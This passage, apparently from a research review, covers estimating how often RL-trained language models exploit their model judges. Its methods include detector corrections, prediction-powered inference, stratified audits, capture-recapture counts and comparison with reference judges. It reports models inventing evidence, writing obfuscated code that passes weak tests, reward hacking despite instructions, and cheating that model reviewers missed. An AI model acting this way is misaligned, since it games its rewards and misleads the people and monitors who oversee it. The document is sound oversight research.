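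Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, correcting the judge with human labels gave a less precise result than using the same number of labels directly. But on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the correction helped when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. By their formula, if a detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise than the expert ratings alone. The true rate must also not be too close to 0 or 1.

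The correction's main advantage is that once researchers know the detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can apply it to later checkpoints without new expert ratings. It remains correct when the exploit rate changes, as long as both stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed another way to combine a few reliable labels with many machine predictions. It makes no assumptions about how the predictions arise. Applied to exploits, the method has three steps. The detector checks every output, experts rate a random sample of them, and researchers add the average difference between the experts and the detector in that sample to the overall flagged rate:

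estimate = flagged rate among all outputs + (expert rate in the sample − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose the detector flags 18% of all outputs. In a random sample of 400, it flags 17.5% and the experts find exploits in 23.5%. The detector's rate is 6 points too low in the sample, so the estimate for all outputs is 18% + 6 points = 24%.

Combining the detector with expert ratings gives a more precise estimate than expert ratings alone if the difference between the expert's and detector's verdicts varies less across outputs than the expert's verdict does. With a poor detector, the combined estimate can be less precise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the detector by how well it predicts the expert ratings. If it doesn't predict them at all, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the expert ratings.

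The table compares the methods using the same detector, assuming 400 expert ratings, a true exploit rate of 23.6%, and no limit on how many outputs the detector can check.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Expert ratings alone | 4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 points |
| *PPI++*, with the best weight | 3.3 points |

With the best weight, the 400 ratings are as informative as about 635 ratings without the detector.

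The disadvantage of prediction-powered inference, as Lee and colleagues show, is that the ratings must come from the same set of outputs as the estimate. Suppose that before training, experts found a 10% exploit rate and the detector flagged 10.5% of outputs, which was half a percentage point too high. If the same detector flags 18% after training and researchers subtract the old half point, they get 17.5% instead of the true 23.6%. The detector hasn't changed, but it misses more exploits because the outputs now contain many more of them. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct rate in this case.

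### When the detector stops working

However, a detector's sensitivity may be quite different after the policy is trained. An untrained policy might mostly exploit the judge with clumsy padding, which is easy to flag, whereas a trained policy might invent specific evidence. If developers use the detector to penalise exploits during training, they also reward the policy for any exploit the detector misses.

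Suppose the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.30 while its specificity stays at 0.95. If it still flags 18% of outputs, the true exploit rate is 0.13 / 0.25, or 52%. Researchers who used the old sensitivity would report 23.6%.

Earlier researchers built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on wrong programs from a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, it did little better than guessing.

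A judge's error rates can vary greatly between models, even when none of them was trained against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions that had an answer key. Its sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, and the true difference was well outside the margin of error.

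*PPI++*, with separate labels for each model, did better but still put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the judge's error rates for the two models, yet the shared correction produced a significant gap even though the models were practically equal. Reusing a detector's error rates can therefore be unsafe even when a check finds no significant change in them.

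*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for a judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them vary by type of output. This could help if, for example, a detector misses more exploits in long answers and training makes answers longer. It would not help with a kind of exploit that was absent from the expert-rated sample. The safest course is to collect some new expert ratings for every policy whose exploit rate researchers report.

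### How many expert ratings a judge can save

If every policy needs new expert ratings, it matters how many of them a model judge can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can more than halve the number of expert ratings needed. This holds even with an unlimited supply of the judge's grades.

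Their proof applies to yes-or-no grades and a random sample of labels. They first show that the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the true grades. With the best possible method, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. They then show that if the judge's grades are right no more often than the model's answers are, and at least half the time, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The most that one label can be worth is therefore 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 labels.

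Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 good and 100 bad, and the judge makes 100 grading mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 bad answers and also rejects 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. ρ² is then 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead accepts 50 bad answers and rejects 50 good ones, each label is worth only about 1.25. The judge is right 90% of the time in both cases, but it makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers to find.

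The same arithmetic limits exploit detectors. If 5% of outputs are exploits and a detector is wrong on 5% or more of outputs, it can at most double the value of each expert rating. When exploits are rare, a detector must therefore be very accurate to exceed that limit. The detector in the earlier example is wrong on about 13% of outputs, fewer than the 23.6% that are exploits, so the limit does not apply to it. Its correlation with the truth is still modest, so each expert rating is worth only about 1.6 ratings used without the detector.

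Dorner and colleagues also measured how many labels a judge could save on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers). With yes-or-no grades, each label used with a judge was worth less than two without one, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give its confidence as a probability raised this value somewhat, but it stayed below two when the graded model was better than the judge.

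The theorem's limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model it grades. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the maximum rises from two to four. A judge may be more accurate because checking is much easier than doing the task, or because it has information that the policy lacks, as when Goel and colleagues gave it a rubric drawn from the original paper. Such a judge may not stay more accurate after a policy has trained against it, because the policy learns to produce the cases that the judge gets wrong. For a frontier model in a field where no better judge exists, it is reasonable to expect a saving of less than half.

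### Whether experts can be fooled

All of these corrections treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Keeping the ratings out of training prevents a policy from learning directly from those experts, but the policy may still learn ways to fool its judge that also fool people.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in separate runs against reward models built from two different sets of human judgements. In the other task, a similar-sized model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The researchers then recruited new people to rate the outputs and paid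 them more for correct verdicts. The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program.

After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In all three runs, people also accepted a much larger share of the wrong outputs.

| Training run | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
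|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards based on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewards based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers calculated these rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the results do not come from a change in which problems it failed. The raters were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Most raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

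The trained models had learned to make their mistakes harder to find. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

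This effect could hide almost all of a rise in the exploit rate. Suppose training raises the true rate from 12% to 22%, and experts accept exploits as often as the readers in the first run accepted wrong answers. The experts would catch 59% of exploits before training and only 35% afterwards. They would report rates of 7.1% and 7.7%, a rise of 0.6 percentage points when the true rise was 10.

The raters in this experiment worked under much worse conditions than a careful expert would. They used all of their three minutes, which is too short to read a 5,000-token passage. In the first run, they were wrong about 43% of the time before the model's training and 58% afterwards, which is worse than chance. They had relevant experience but did not specialize in the passages' subjects. Wen and colleagues did not test how more capable raters or longer time limits would change the results.

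The newer study by Goel and colleagues gave specialists 45 minutes. The specialists noticed that the trained policy's plans were more complicated and less clear, so they were not simply impressed by everything the training judge rewarded. But nobody carried out the plans, so it is unknown whether the specialists were right to consider them sounder. Rubric training may have taught the policy to mention confounders and extra checks in ways that persuade a reader without improving the research.

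Researchers can reduce the risk that experts miss exploits by asking them to verify specific claims before giving an overall grade, and to record what evidence they checked. They can also have a second group examine some of the outputs the first group accepted, with no time limit. If the second group finds few exploits in the accepted outputs from the untrained policy but many in those from the trained policy, the first group's ratings understate how much exploitation rose after training. Exploits that both groups miss will still be missing from the estimate.

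## Auditing the highest-scoring outputs

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the exploit rate, but when exploits are rare, experts spend nearly all their time reviewing honest answers. Auditing the highest-scoring outputs puts more of that time where exploits are most common. These are also the outputs people receive when a developer selects by score.

### Why exploits gather at the top

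Even a rare exploit can dominate the top scores. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an exploit that adds two standard deviations to the score, and scores otherwise follow a bell curve. Exploits then make up about half of the top 5% of outputs and about 85% of the top 1%. Researchers who checked this judge on a random sample would find a serious mistake in only one output in 20.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much a judge's errors matter at each level of score. Developers usually add a penalty in training that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Let λ be the strength of the penalty, and let *u* be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. If *q*(*u*) is the true quality of answers at that level, the best policy under the penalty has an average quality of

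∫ *q*(*u*) e^(*u*/λ) d*u* / ∫ e^(*u*/λ) d*u*

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The exponential gives high scores most of the weight. With λ = 0.1, the top tenth of answers receives 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues then computed the results for judges with different faults. When a judge ranked the best answers in reverse order, quality looked acceptable under light optimisation but collapsed under heavier optimisation. A judge that ranked only the top 10% correctly did almost as well as a perfect one under moderate optimisation. The calculation shows why errors at the top matter most, but it assumes that a judge's score depends only on true quality, whereas real exploits work through features such as length. It therefore can't be used to predict how many of the highest-scoring outputs are exploits.

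### Agreement on average and choice between answers

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with a trusted reference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether a judge with a respectable correlation also selects good answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions, and Landesberg compared its choices with a stored reference score for every answer.

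The correlation across all answers was 0.47, but keeping the answer that GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

The correlation was misleading because it mostly reflected differences between questions. Some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and the judge's scores and the reference scores largely agree on which questions these are. Such differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, but they don't help in choosing between four answers to the same question. Within a question, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it gave tied scores to about two-thirds of the pairs it had to separate.

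A validation set can make this problem worse. When Landesberg included deliberately unhelpful answers, the correlation rose to 0.82, but the judge was no better at choosing between answers of similar quality. When there were only two answers, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a smaller test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

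The reference scores probably came from a model rather than experts, because *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used GPT-5 as the reference for a very similar set of answers. But Landesberg found much the same pattern on 512 mathematics problems with known answers, where selection achieved about 30% of the possible improvement. Nobody had trained a policy against these judges, so the losses came from ties and ordinary errors. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge could make selection even worse.

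### Exploits found through odd scores

Researchers have found some exploits by noticing scores that looked too good. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, inspected unusually high scores and reported that recent models were reward hacking. According to METR figures reprinted by MIRI, the rate of reward hacking in one comparison was 80% with the original prompt and 70% when the prompt asked the model not to do it.

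Auditing the highest-scoring outputs suits programming, where a result can be too good to be possible. With a model judge, an excellent, honest essay may also get the maximum score, so a high score alone is rarely suspicious.

A sudden jump during training can still reveal an exploit. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes an exploit found by accident in a study of something else. The study trained four models with each of four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, a small model answered general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. Starting at about step 400, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct on a separate set of questions rose from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed this jump.

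Su took 150 responses from the end of training and searched them for the correct answer. GPT-4o had judged 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% contained the answer. By these figures, GPT-4o had credited about 40 responses that lacked the answer, compared with one for the untrained model. Grading the same responses five times gave nearly identical results, so random variation in the judge did not cause these errors. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% seen during training.

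The trained model wrote long responses with headings, bullet points and sections of invented "key context". To test whether formatting alone could raise the score, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the untrained model's responses while keeping the answers the same. The share judged correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, still well below the trained model's 31.3%, so formatting probably explains only part of the exploit. GPT-4o may also have changed more than the format.

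Auditors can run the same test on essays or advice, because it needs no answer key. They change the style, keep the content and check whether the score changes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a study of AI research and peer review, reports that AI reviewers' scores also change when the rhetoric changes but the content stays the same.

Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and did not see the exploit again. The new prompt may have prevented it, but the exploit had appeared in only one of 16 runs and might not have recurred anyway. The exploit was also unusually easy to notice. A score that rose by a few points every hundred steps would have looked like ordinary learning.

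### Planning an audit

Researchers can plan an audit in advance instead of relying on someone to notice an unusual curve. They divide the outputs into bands by the training judge's score, such as the top 10% and the rest, then sample at random from each band and record the share of the band they sampled. If the developer keeps one of several answers to each question, researchers should assign the bands by each answer's rank among the answers to the same question, because ranking all the answers together would fill the top band with answers to easy questions.

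The auditors try to prove that each output is bad, because a successful exploit would fool an ordinary rater, who judges only whether an answer seems good. They look for a false claim, a missing requirement or a passage that adds nothing, and write down the evidence so that someone else can check it.

Earlier studies suggest starting with the material that training adds to answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that reward an answer for including something, but lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% among those about avoiding faults. The answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), medical policies learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easy ones. Auditors can guard against this by deciding what the answer most needs to contain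 before they see its rubric. For the patient with a stent, that is how often to attend check-ups.

Auditors should also keep looking after they find one fault. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which model auditors examined records of an AI agent's trades that contained two rule violations. The auditors reported exactly one of the two in 62% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the condition. Stopping after the first fault doesn't affect a count of bad outputs, but it makes a count of individual exploits too low.

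Checking a citation requires opening the source. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers and tested 12 AI reviewers on them. On astrophysics papers, the only reviewer that always fetched the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors, while the best of the others caught 26.7%. That advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training data covered that literature. There, the same reviewer caught 53.3% of the citation errors and the best of the others caught 60.0%.

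To check research done by an AI system, auditors also need the code and the logs. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer who sees only the paper cannot tell whether its experiments took place. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a model to decide whether AI-written research contained faults such as selective reporting. The model was 51% accurate, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% accurate when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same work.

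Auditors told to prove that outputs are bad will condemn some good ones. To measure how often this happens, researchers mix in outputs that they have good reason to believe are honest and don't tell the auditors which they are. Those outputs need checking too. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a model auditor flagged 12 of 74 scientific reports that Dong had built to be free of errors, an apparent false-alarm rate of 16%. Reading the flags one by one showed that 8 were for real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, so only 4 were mistakes.

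### When the auditor is a model

Model auditors can examine far more outputs than people can, but a policy that has learned to impress a model judge may also impress a model auditor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects that were hard to check automatically, and he often had a separate copy of the model review the work.

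The reviews were reasonable in fairly simple cases. On harder work, reviewers sometimes wrongly concluded from the write-up that the project had succeeded, occasionally even when they had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. They were much more likely to miss cheating that nobody had told them to look for. Greenblatt also found that reviewers' assessments could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better while accomplishing less.

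These observations come from one user's experience and include no systematic counts. Greenblatt says his way of using the models makes such behaviour more common and more visible. He estimated about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year.

Some commenters replied that current models do not scheme or take strategic steps to hide their mistakes, and that they generally admit to them when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked. In one of his projects, a model that was merging several approaches didn't mention that one of them had cheated, but said so as soon as he asked. Other commenters thought that many of the failures might reflect limited ability as much as bad motives. The models' admissions suggest that auditors could easily add a step in which they ask the policy what it left out or faked. They could use anything it admits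 as a lead, though a denial would be only weak evidence that the output is sound.

Controlled tests support the observation that reviewers need to know what to look for. Dong asked a model to audit 56 defective programs that had passed their visible tests. The model flagged 10 of them, and 25 when an added sentence told it to find what those tests did not cover. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request for a review with 978 lines of instructions. On astrophysics papers, the detection rate rose from 11.9% to 37.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36.7% to 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but hardly changed from about 60% for GPT-5.5.

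### Turning the findings into a rate

Suppose a policy has written 1,000 outputs. Auditors examine 50 of the 100 with the highest scores and find 20 exploits. They also examine 50 of the other 900 and find 2.

| Band | Outputs | Audited | Exploits found | Rate | Estimated exploits in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40 |
| All others | 900 | 50 | 2 | 4% | 36 |
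| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 22 | | 76 |

The estimated exploit rate is 76 in 1,000, or 7.6%. Simply dividing the 22 exploits found by the 100 outputs audited would give 22%, almost three times as much, because half of the audited outputs came from a band that holds only a tenth of the total. The correct calculation weights each band's rate by the band's share of all outputs:

*r* = Σ (*N*ᵦ / *N*) × (*x*ᵦ / *n*ᵦ)

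Here *N* is the number of outputs, *N*ᵦ the number in band *b*, *n*ᵦ the number audited there and *x*ᵦ the number of exploits found. Each audited output in the top band represents 2 outputs, and each one in the lower band represents 18.

The 7.6% covers everything the policy writes, while the 40% is closer to what users would receive if the developer kept only the top-scoring tenth, so both are worth reporting.

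The estimate of 7.6% has a margin of error of about 4.9 points, nearly all of it from the lower band. Finding two exploits in 50 outputs there is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%, or between 4 and 123 exploits among the band's 900 outputs. A simple random sample of 100 would have given about the same margin, so this audit gave more information about the top band without making the overall rate more precise.

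A different split works better if the main aim is to estimate the overall rate. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the best sample size for each band is proportional to the number of items in it multiplied by their standard deviation. Here that means auditing about 22 outputs from the top band and 78 from the rest, which reduces the margin to about 4.2 points. Researchers don't know the rates in advance, but they can estimate them roughly with a small pilot audit.

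False alarms in the lower band can badly distort the total. If the auditors wrongly flag 4% of honest outputs, they would flag an average of 2 of the 50 even if the lower band contained no exploits. Correcting both bands for false alarms, with the formula already used for imperfect detectors, would lower the estimate from 7.6% to 3.8%. A second auditor should therefore check every output flagged as an exploit in the lower band.

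### Estimating what the auditors missed

The weighted rate counts only the exploits that auditors found. If two auditors examine the same outputs without seeing each other's results, the overlap between their findings indicates how many exploits both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

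Suppose the first auditor finds 30 exploits, the second finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 30, or 40%. If that auditor also found 40% of all the exploits, the 24 finds imply a total of 24 / 0.40 = 60. In general,

estimated total = (first auditor's finds × second auditor's finds) / finds in common

Together the auditors found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different exploits, so about 18 of the estimated 60 remain unfound. Because the counts are so small, the estimated total has a margin of error of about 16 either way. If auditors missed the same share of exploits in the 1,000-output example and raised no false alarms, the rate would rise from 7.6% to about 10.9%.

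The calculation assumes that the exploits one auditor finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Usually they are easier, because both auditors tend to notice an obviously false statistic and miss a subtle misreading of a source. The estimate is then too low. If the outputs contain another 40 exploits that neither auditor would recognise, the true total is 100, but the auditors' lists don't change and the formula still gives 60. The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor concentrates on citations and the other on medical content, few exploits will appear on both lists even if the two have missed very little.

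The auditors' individual accuracy does not show how often they err on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on errors by clinicians and language models, gives an example in which clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71% of cases, but a model with the same accuracy could fail on the same cases as the clinicians. Showing that the overlap is small takes a lot of data. In that example, a pair with independent errors would pass the paper's proposed test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000.

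Two copies of one model are an especially poor pair for auditing because they may overlook the same violations. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate copies of the same model audited a study and found real errors in it. The researchers noted this risk and therefore repeated two of the main analyses with a model from another family.

Using models from several families helps, but they can still all miss the same fault. Dong had models audit 110 programs that hidden tests had already shown to be defective. Twenty readings by models from three families missed 57 of these programs and flagged 36% of correct ones. After forty readings by models from six families, 32 of the defective programs remained unflagged.

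## Comparing the training judge with other judges

Auditors can examine only a small share of a policy's outputs, but a second model judge can grade all of them throughout training. If the second judge's score levels off or falls while the training judge's score keeps rising, the policy has probably started to exploit the training judge. This comparison needs no expert ratings, but it can't detect exploits that work on both judges.

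### Setting up the comparison

Researchers choose one or more reference judges, usually models that are stronger than the training judge and come from other developers. They also set aside questions that the policy never trains on. At regular intervals, the policy answers these questions, and every judge grades the same answers with the same rubric and instructions, so that any difference in the scores comes from the judges. The researchers then plot each judge's average score over time. The curves usually rise together at first, and the point where they diverge shows roughly when exploitation began.

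A reference judge would often make a better training judge, but using it to grade every answer in a training run costs too much. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much to read the same text, and they could afford to use it once every 20 training steps.

### A weak training judge and a strong one

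Mahmoud and colleagues used this method to find out how much a better training judge helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers Qwen2.5-7B gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

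Every 25 iterations, the judges graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each subject. The table gives the exploitation rate, which is the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | First window | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
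| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

The problem also occurred with larger policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The weak judge's average scores also diverged from the panel's during training. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini similarly improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and had barely dropped by step 450. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench responses, so this check still relied on a model judge, and one from the same developer as both training judges.

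On ordinary answers, the two training judges had similar agreement with medical experts, scoring 76 (GPT-4o-mini) and 80 (GPT-OSS-120B) out of 100, but GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits during training. The two judges made nearly the same kinds of mistake, in roughly equal shares. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, that only implied the required point, or that made a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini thus mostly made the same mistakes as the stronger judge, but more of them, which is a reason to suspect that the panel makes some of them too.

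### How far to trust unanimous rejection

Mahmoud and colleagues regard the exploitation rate as a lower bound, but this holds only if the three panel models don't wrongly reject the same criteria. In a check against experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, unanimous rejection scored about 80 out of 100, no better than the individual panel members. Yet on the policy's answers, each member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The contrast suggests that the models share many of their mistakes, although the two figures use different measures and different answers, and experts also disagree with one another. If experts would have accepted 15% of the new credits that the panel rejected, the final medical exploitation rate would be 55% instead of 65%.

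An unreliable training judge also produces new credits by chance. Suppose the medical policy has stopped changing and meets 300 of 1,000 criteria. Suppose also that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits 103 criteria and wrongly rejects 68, the rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured before training, but makes its mistakes on different criteria each time. Between one grading and the next, about 88 unmet criteria and 53 met ones would switch from rejected to credited. The exploitation rate would be 88 of 141 new credits, or 62%, even though the policy had not changed.

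Real improvement adds deserved credits, which keeps the rate low early in training. As improvement slows, the rate could drift up towards 62% without any new exploits, and the final medical rate was 65%. Chance probably doesn't explain all of this, because the same calculation gives 61% for GPT-OSS-120B, whose measured rate stayed at 15% to 21% even after improvement had slowed. Random errors at a steady rate also can't raise the training judge's average score while the panel's stays flat. So the exploits are probably real, but the climb from 39% to 65% may exaggerate their growth. Researchers can measure the effect of chance by having the same checkpoint answer every question twice and calculating the rate between the two sets of answers.

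### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three strong models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. A language model gives a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to write any given answer. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then compared the probability of those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

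Δ = average of [log *P*(answer | question) − log *P*(answer | question, rubric)]

Each logarithm was divided by the number of tokens in the answer so that long answers would not dominate. Δ is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric.

Δ had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score in the four main runs. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because any two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, both peaked in the middle of training, but the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13 points of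 the panel's score, compared with up to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

Δ can help decide when to stop training, but it does not give an exploit rate. It also depends on the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, so it gave no warning of what happened when the panel compared answers without a rubric.

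### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final policy from the medical run under GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained policy. The models chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its answers had become almost three times as long.

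The instructions for the comparison without a rubric probably contributed to this reversal. They told the models to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. They also tied the correctness score to the number of false claims, so a longer answer could lose points even if the same share of its claims were true. A patient may reasonably mind the extra errors, but the lower score does not show that the policy became less accurate per claim.

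The reversal was milder on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of questions when it graded with the rubric, and the untrained policy on 57% when it graded without it. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics, so the milder reversal is consistent with one-sided rubrics having caused much of the problem. At least one reference judge should therefore grade without the rubric, using instructions that experts have checked for a bias towards short or long answers.

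### A reference score that rises and falls

Yang and colleagues found a clearer decline. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and tested it on the hardest HealthBench conversations. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. In a science run, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. By then, the training judge was awarding 98% of the available points on the medical training questions and 95% on the science ones.

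A bias in the reference judge could explain this divergence if it depends on style, but not if it is constant. Suppose the share of answers written to a rigid template grows from 20% at the peak to 100% at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then need an extreme bias to produce the 22-point fall in science, marking such answers down by about 27 points for their style alone. In medicine, where the reference score fell by only about 3 points, a penalty of 4 points would be enough.

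In medicine, the gap between the judges widened mostly because the training judge's score rose, so the science result is much stronger evidence that quality fell. But every late science answer hit the length limit, and some may have lost points for being cut off. Having the reference judge regrade some answers without the template would test for a style bias.

The comparison can also show whether a remedy works. Yang and colleagues left a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut would be rewarded every time. The training judge's scores showed no benefit in either subject, and in medicine the score barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.6%. But late in training the reference score was higher than in the ordinary run, by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Each figure compares single training runs, so the 2-point difference could be chance.

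### Exploits that fool every judge

Suppose three reference judges each miss 20% of exploits. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same exploit 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that one exploit in ten fools every judge, and that each judge independently misses about 11% of the rest, so each still misses 20% overall. All three then miss about 10.1% of exploits, over twelve times as many. Adding more judges that are fooled by the same exploits can't bring this figure below 10%.

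In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a blind spot of this kind made the comparison fail completely. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges on its grades, then used the smaller judges to train the policies. When the training judge gave a score straight away, its score rose and the reference score eventually fell, as usual. When the training judge had learned from the reference's written reasoning and wrote out its own reasoning before scoring, both scores rose. The reference score climbed especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps.

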